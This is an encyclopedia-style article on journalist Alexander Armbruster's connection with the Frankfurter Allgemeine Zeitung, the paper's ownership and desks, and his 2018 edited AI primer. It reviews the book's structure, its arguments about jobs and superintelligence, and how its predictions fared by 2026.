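# Alexander Armbruster's career as business and technology editor at the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung

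## Armbruster's training and posts at the newspaper

Alexander Armbruster is a German journalist who worked on a series about artificial intelligence (AI) in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a national daily based in Frankfurt. In 2018 he edited a book that grew out of the series, *Künstliche Intelligenz für jedermann* ("Artificial Intelligence for Everyone"), which is the firmest public evidence of his connection with the paper. In the foreword, Armbruster (2018) writes of "our series" in the FAZ and of encouragement from "our readers". He signs for himself and "the team of authors" and gives no job title.

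### How the FAZ is run

The FAZ first appeared on 1 November 1949. It grew out of the national edition of a Mainz newspaper, with start-up money mainly from companies in southern Germany. These companies wanted a paper committed to the social market economy, the combination of free markets and social protection that Ludwig Erhard championed as West Germany's first economics minister. Braunberger gives the fullest short account of the paper's later history in *Die Wahrheit der Tatsachen* ("The Truth of the Facts"), its 2024 anniversary book. Although the paper published this history itself, the account is specific about who owns what and who decides what.

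The owners gave up the right to set the paper's intellectual, political and economic line, which German newspaper proprietors normally keep. A contract gives this right to a small board of publishers, who are independent of the owners and formally equal to one another. In 1959, once the paper was reliably profitable and the founding companies had recovered their money, they transferred their shares to the FAZIT-Stiftung, a non-profit company that now holds about 94 percent. The publishers hold the rest and pass their stakes on to their successors when they leave. The FAZIT-Stiftung must spend its funds on charitable purposes and cannot subsidise the FAZ, so the paper has to cover its own costs.

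The FAZ (2026) listed four publishers on its front page of 28 March: Gerald Braunberger, Jürgen Kaube, Carsten Knop and Berthold Kohler. Armbruster is not one of them.

Below the board, the newsroom divides into desks, each with its own editors and a good deal of independence; Braunberger calls the organisation decentralised. The paper's main sections include politics, business, culture and sport. Hardly any other medium matched the business desk's influence on politics and society, according to Universität Würzburg's *Die FAZ* (2020), a press release on historical research into the desk. In the 1950s its reporting helped to popularise the social market economy, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. Erhard wrote regularly for the business pages, as did the economists Wilhelm Röpke and Friedrich August von Hayek.

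In *Marktwirtschaft schreiben* ("Writing the Market Economy"), the historian Kutzner (2019) draws on archive material that nobody else had access to and describes business journalists whom leading figures in the economy confided in. This is good evidence of the desk's past influence, but the study only covers the years up to 1992, so it cannot show how much influence the desk still had when the AI series began a quarter of a century later.

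### What the job titles mean

The English word "editor" covers several German newspaper titles that differ widely in rank. An editor (*Redakteur*) is a staff journalist who writes and edits but does not necessarily head anything. A responsible editor (*Verantwortlicher Redakteur*) is accountable for a section of the paper or its website. The publishers (*Herausgeber*) of the FAZ jointly direct the whole newspaper as a board.

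*Herausgeber* can mean a publisher of the FAZ, but it is also the ordinary German word for someone who puts together a book by several authors. The only record of Armbruster with this title uses the second sense. The title page of the 2018 book has "Hg.", the usual abbreviation, after his name. This means that he edited the volume, not that he was a publisher of the newspaper or held a post there under that title.

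The two uses are easy to confuse because both apply to Braunberger. The title page of the anniversary book has the same "Hg." after Braunberger's name, for the same reason, but Braunberger also signs the foreword as "Herausgeber der F.A.Z.", where the word means a member of the board. Translating both as "editor" would lose this difference, while using "publisher" for both would imply that Armbruster has a rank he has not been shown to hold.

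### His career

The series had been running since summer 2017 when the book came out in 2018, so Armbruster was working with the FAZ by 2018 at the latest. He may have been there for years before that, or have joined the series after it started. The phrase "our series" places him on the team that produced it. He was therefore likely on staff, but the phrase doesn't confirm this or show which desk he belonged to.

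No profile, speaker biography, FAZ author page or entry in the paper's imprint (the notice naming the people responsible for a German newspaper) found so far gives Armbruster's education, how he entered journalism, his first or later posts at the paper, or his current title. No articles or podcast episodes from 2025 or 2026 under his name have been found either. He may be, or may have been, the editor responsible for online business coverage, but no source found so far confirms this.

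If a source confirmed that he held that post, it would show that he was responsible for the website's business section, but not that he was in charge of the paper's reporting on technology or AI, which the FAZ spreads across several formats and people.

### Who covers the digital economy

The subject has its own page in the print edition. On 21 March, the FAZ (2022) ran page 21, part of the business section, under the heading "Digitec". By 26 May, the FAZ (2026) was using the heading "Digitalwirtschaft" ("digital economy") on page 21. The matching page number suggests that the page was renamed, though two issues four years apart are thin evidence.

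The FAZ launched a subscription to its website in autumn 2018, and in 2023 digital subscriptions and single sales together passed those of the printed paper for the first time, Braunberger reports. The paper's digital expansion also includes newsletters and podcasts.

The older of the paper's two main podcasts in this field dates from 30 May 2018 and was formerly called D:ECONOMY. In the programme description of FAZ's *F.A.Z. Digitalwirtschaft* (2018), "the editors of the FAZ" discuss the digital economy, networked industry and technology, among themselves and with guests. The range is wide. Three episodes from April 2025 dealt with:

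- American tariffs and what they meant for technology shares and for Apple's supply chains;
- the payments company Secupay and its founder, Hans-Peter Weber;
- the coming EU rules on pay transparency, with Claus Vormann, a professor in Dortmund.

The programme's description doesn't include the hosts' names, so it doesn't show whether Armbruster is one of the editors who speak on it.

Holger Schmidt, an economist, heads the FAZ's editorial team for "Newsletters and Verticals" and its Digital Economy Briefing, according to *Prof. Dr. Holger Schmidt*, a speaker biography on the website of the software company Matrix42. "Verticals" is a trade term for specialised products aimed at readers in one field. *Speakers*, the programme of the Tech Show Frankfurt trade fair in May 2026, gives him the same title. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, but these two agree and are specific about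 what Schmidt runs.

Schmidt also co-hosts the paper's AI podcast with Peter Buxmann (TU Darmstadt, *FAZ Podcast Künstliche Intelligenz*). It began on 4 April 2021 and focuses on how companies use AI (FAZ, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2021). The guest in an April 2025 episode was Mark Klein, chief digital officer of the insurance group Ergo, where 60 percent of employees were by then using AI. The podcast was still running in March 2026, with an episode on using AI to recognise diseases and predict their course (FAZ, *F.A.Z. Künstliche Intelligenz*).

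Another FAZ technology podcast, *F.A.Z. Bornschein*, also has an outside host. The digital strategist Christoph Bornschein questions invited specialists and is willing to argue with them. Buxmann and Schmidt both research AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The choice of hosts therefore does not reliably show who in the newsroom covers AI from day to day, and Armbruster's absence from the AI podcast does not mean that he has stopped covering the subject.

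## The 2017 newspaper series and the 2018 book on artificial intelligence

Armbruster writes in the foreword that every contribution to the book builds on the FAZ's series, which ran under the title "Künstliche Intelligenz". The contributions may have been revised for the book. The opening chapter, at least, refers to the physicist Stephen Hawking as dead, so it was finished after he died in March 2018, well after the series began in summer 2017.

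Frankfurter Allgemeine Buch published the book with the cheerful subtitle *Wie wir von schlauen Computern profitieren* ("How We Benefit from Clever Computers").

Suhrkamp had already published a book of FAZ articles on technology in 2015. *Technologischer Totalitarismus* ("Technological Totalitarianism") collected a debate from the newspaper and was edited by its late publisher, Frank Schirrmacher. *The Ghost in the Machine* (2018), the Frankfurt Book Fair's selection of new German books on AI, credits Schirrmacher with defining the German debate on digitisation and AI more than anyone else. His contributors were politicians, novelists and critics of the technology industry, whereas Armbruster's book is a primer for people who know nothing about the subject.

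### What editing the book shows

Armbruster's role as volume editor is decent evidence that by 2018 people at the newspaper trusted him with AI as a subject. It doesn't show that he thought up the series, wrote most of it, directed the paper's reporting on AI or had technical training. The book had several authors and its opening chapter carries no byline, so the chapter's claims can't be attributed to him personally, although as volume editor he shares responsibility for including them.

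The FAZ's own imprint published the book, so no outside publishing house had to decide that it was worth printing. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's book arm also published an AI book that year, by the journalist Andrian Kreye.

No review of Armbruster's book has turned up. It had many competitors. The book fair's selection includes 36 titles, most of them from 2018, but not his. Alexander Roesler alone chose the titles, so the omission is weak evidence of the book's quality.

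Manuela Lenzen's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a rival introduction published by C. H. Beck, received press attention. Lenzen is a freelance science journalist who also writes for the FAZ. The bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes praise from the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Handelsblatt, NZZ am Sonntag and Die Presse. Blurbs on a sales page are hand-picked, so they are better evidence that a book was noticed than that it is good. Armbruster's book probably drew less attention, though rival newspapers also have little reason to review a book made from another paper's series.

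### How the book is built

According to the foreword, the book covers basic ideas and leading figures, without mathematics. Readers can start anywhere, because the authors explain important points again, at least briefly, wherever they come up. This suits material from a newspaper series, whose readers may miss instalments. The examples were current when the book went to press.

| Part | Chapters | Length | Subjects |
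|---|---|---|---|
| I. Basics and debates | 7 | about 40 pages | history of AI, computers beating human players, the economy, rules, the "singularity" |
| II. Companies | 14 | about 60 pages | Google, Facebook, Siemens, carmakers, chips, translation, automated investment |
| III. Researchers | 9 | about 40 pages | portraits, German laboratories, competition for talent |
| IV. Visions and dangers | 7 | about 30 pages | China, war, opaque systems, crime, machine-written fiction |

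Companies get the most space in the book, and one of the questions in the foreword is who makes money from the technology. Part II opens with an interview with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI researcher, comes next and wants computer science to be a compulsory school subject. The physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has the last chapter before the afterword. Pichai also provides one of the book's two mottoes, urging society to use AI's advantages and minimise its drawbacks. He and LeCun both worked for companies with large investments in AI, which is useful for a beginner to know when reading them.

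The book also has a particular focus on Germany, according to its foreword. It has chapters on a German AI "hotspot", the country's best laboratories and "Industrie 4.0", the German label for networked manufacturing. It also portrays a German researcher in Upper Austria whose ideas Google and Apple use, almost certainly Sepp Hochreiter. He heads the Institute for Machine Learning in Linz, the capital of Upper Austria, according to a profile by the engineering society IEEE CAS.

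Hochreiter identified a basic obstacle to training neural networks with many layers. A network learns by passing a correction signal back through its layers, and in a deep network the signal tends to fade or grow out of control. His remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM), lets a network keep information over a long sequence, such as a sentence. He set it out in his diploma thesis in 1991 and published it in 1997. The book's opening chapter presents Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber as the two most important German contributors to the field and notes that Google rebuilt its translation service with LSTM.

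### The AI boom and the cat experiment

The opening chapter, "Ein Schnellkurs in Künstlicher Intelligenz" ("A Crash Course in Artificial Intelligence"), starts with the hopes of the time, which it compares to a "quasi-religious" expectation of salvation. It then goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" and raised money for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, now regarded as the birth of the field. The name was also effective marketing. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, quoted in the chapter, thinks people would have seen the field's progress as ordinary automation if it had had a duller name.

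The decades after Dartmouth brought several booms, each followed by disappointment and a so-called AI winter. The chapter attributes the boom of the 2010s to much more computing power, huge amounts of data and a small group of experts. Its main example is an experiment from 2011 and 2012 at Google Brain, then a new AI unit. Andrew Ng, a professor at Stanford, and colleagues connected 16,000 processors and had a program analyse ten million YouTube videos for several days. The program learned to pick out cats, although nobody had told it during training which pictures contained one. Jeff Dean, who led the work with Ng, said it had in essence invented the concept of a cat.

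The researchers' 2012 paper, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, makes a more modest claim. The team trained a network on one still image from each of the ten million videos, not on the videos themselves. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network had to encode each image and rebuild it from the code, which rewards it for picking up recurring patterns. Afterwards the researchers showed it pictures whose contents they knew and looked for individual units that reacted to particular things. One reacted strongly to cat faces, another to human faces. So the network found the pattern by itself, and people then recognised it as a cat.

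The example works well in a beginner's book. Programmers of an older kind of system would have had to describe what a cat looks like, whereas this one learned it from data. But the example was not typical, because most successful image recognition at the time relied on pictures that people had already labelled. A reader could therefore conclude that machines needed less human help than they did.

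The chapter's dates also suggest that the three causes it gives for the boom were not equally important. LSTM was about twenty years old when the boom began, and the ideas largely existed before the computers and data they needed.

A weaker example is IBM's Watson system, which needed only ten minutes to analyse the genome of a 76-year-old man with a brain tumour and propose a treatment. The chapter reports Watson's speed but not whether the proposal was any good, which matters more for a medical tool. The example also involves only one patient.

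### Why jobs and liability come before superintelligence

Towards the end of the chapter the writer takes up the fear that a computer might one day surpass the human brain in every respect. Hawking expected this within a hundred years and thought it would be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last. The book mostly sets this debate aside, for reasons that come down to three premises:

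1. People know very little about whether machines will take over. No superintelligent computer exists, and the computer scientist William Press once told a symposium that after a debate on the question his listeners would go home about as well informed as they had come.
2. The debate mainly frightens people. Press added that his listeners might leave more scared, and the chapter's writer finds the subject chiefly useful for creepy films and novels.
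3. Questions about the foreseeable uses of AI matter more, such as which jobs will disappear, which new ones will appear and who pays when a self-driving car causes damage.

The writer adds that the book's team faced the same choice as Press and decided the same way.

People can reason about a superintelligent machine before anyone builds one, and whole books had done so by 2018, though nobody could yet study such a machine. The chapter lists three of these books, including *Superintelligence*, but only as signs of anxiety, and doesn't discuss their arguments. Press's remark is a good joke but a weak argument. The writer is also less cautious elsewhere, finding it "fairly certain" that computers will one day converse more or less like people. It is easier, though, to predict that a machine will have some ability than to predict what it would do with it.

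The claim about fright has the least support. The chapter offers no survey or experiment, only Press's guess and a suggestion, drawn from the theologian Linus Hauser, that the debate may reflect people's irritation with themselves. That might explain where the fear comes from, but not whether it is justified. The writer also points out that people have coped with cars that are faster than they are and cranes that are stronger. This is a fair answer to hurt pride, but it doesn't help much with the worry about losing control, because a crane doesn't choose what to lift.

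The book also contains a counterexample to the idea that discussing superintelligence only scares people. Armbruster praises Tegmark for thinking about it "in a very constructive way", so such a discussion can evidently do more than frighten. According to *Max Tegmark*, a profile page from the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark expects AI to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove that it was beneficial. The title of the book's interview mentions only the hopeful possibility, that humanity can flourish as never before. Oertelt's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, an interview about Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, has a similarly optimistic title, but its introduction includes his warning to think quickly and openly about the problems ahead.

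The case for jobs and liability is much better, because these questions needed answers soon and German institutions were already working on them. A federal ethics commission presented 20 theses on automated driving in June 2017, shortly before the newspaper series started. APuZ (2018), a German civic-education magazine, reports that the commission ruled out choosing between potential accident victims by age or sex, but thought that programming cars to reduce the number of people hurt might be defensible.

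The newspaper kept to the same priorities in *Arbeit der Zukunft* (2019), its dossier on the future of work, so they were probably not a personal preference of Armbruster's. The dossier has articles on old and new jobs, on why the world needs a "robot law" and on AI that people don't understand.

The chapter's discussion of jobs relies on Wolfgang Wahlster, then president of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Wahlster expected AI to support human work without completely replacing it, and some occupations to disappear while others emerged, as in earlier technical revolutions. He may turn out to be right, but he headed an AI institute, and the chapter gives no figures to support his analogy.

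A more basic difficulty, which the chapter does not answer, is that a question can be easy to foresee and still matter less than one that is hard to foresee. If a machine could do irreversible harm, knowing little about it would be a reason to start early.

In practice, though, the book does not defer the grave risks. Part I has a chapter on the singularity, the idea that machines might improve themselves until they leave humans behind. Part IV has chapters on machines that wage war, systems whose workings people cannot see, and Tegmark's views. Going by the contents list, these four chapters fill a little over 20 pages. The chapter on the economy has eight pages, and the one on whether AI needs rules has three, fewer than the one on the singularity. The argument fails as a ranking of dangers, but it is a sensible enough reason to start beginners on something more concrete.

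### The book's predictions in 2026

The chapter quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's quip that computers seem to have reached their limits, but that such statements tend to sound silly five years later. Its writer therefore declines to say when two developments will come, only that both almost certainly will. They are the first fully self-driving car and a computer with enough common sense to hold a discussion that hardly differs from one with a human. Without dates, such predictions can hardly fail, and readers can check only whether they have come true yet.

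The driverless car arguably existed before the book came out. In November 2017 Waymo, a sister company of Google, announced that it was testing cars on public roads near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened a driverless taxi service there to the public in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. The book's test did not include the harder requirement that a car be able to drive anywhere, in any weather.

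Germany has also dealt with part of the liability question. A 2021 law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas under human technical supervision, and the vehicle's keeper is liable for damage regardless of fault, as with other cars.

Conversation took a few years longer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, researchers in San Diego, had judges chat by text with a person and a machine at once for five minutes and then decide which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. That meets the book's standard for conversation, at least over five minutes.

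Whether such a system has common sense is a separate question, and LeCun, one of the book's interviewees, is sceptical. In 2018 his employer, Facebook, was working on programs with common sense. He left the company at the end of 2025 and now develops AI models for robots and industry. In a 2026 Handelsblatt interview, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, he calls language models a dead end that will not lead to human-level intelligence. He also thinks the threat to humanity is exaggerated, because he doesn't consider these systems intelligent. People can have the discussions that the book predicted whether or not he is right about what goes on inside the machines.

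The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses the debate that the book kept in the background. It regulates everyday uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants, and also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act thus covers both the foreseeable questions and the remote ones that the book separated. Jürgen Kühling, chair of Germany's Monopolies Commission, discussed the Act on the FAZ's AI podcast. TU Darmstadt lists the episode under his remark that regulators were at last focusing on "really dangerous AI".

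Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published policies that call for stricter safeguards when their models show signs of dangerous abilities, including those that could make a model hard to control.

The impatience with the subject found in the book persists in Germany. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Risiko Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an analysis from October, treats the debate over whether AI will kill everyone as out of hand. That same month, a researcher, an ethicist and a digital expert argued about the risks on Markus Lanz's talk show, which Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* ("Is AI already superintelligent?", 2026) reported on.
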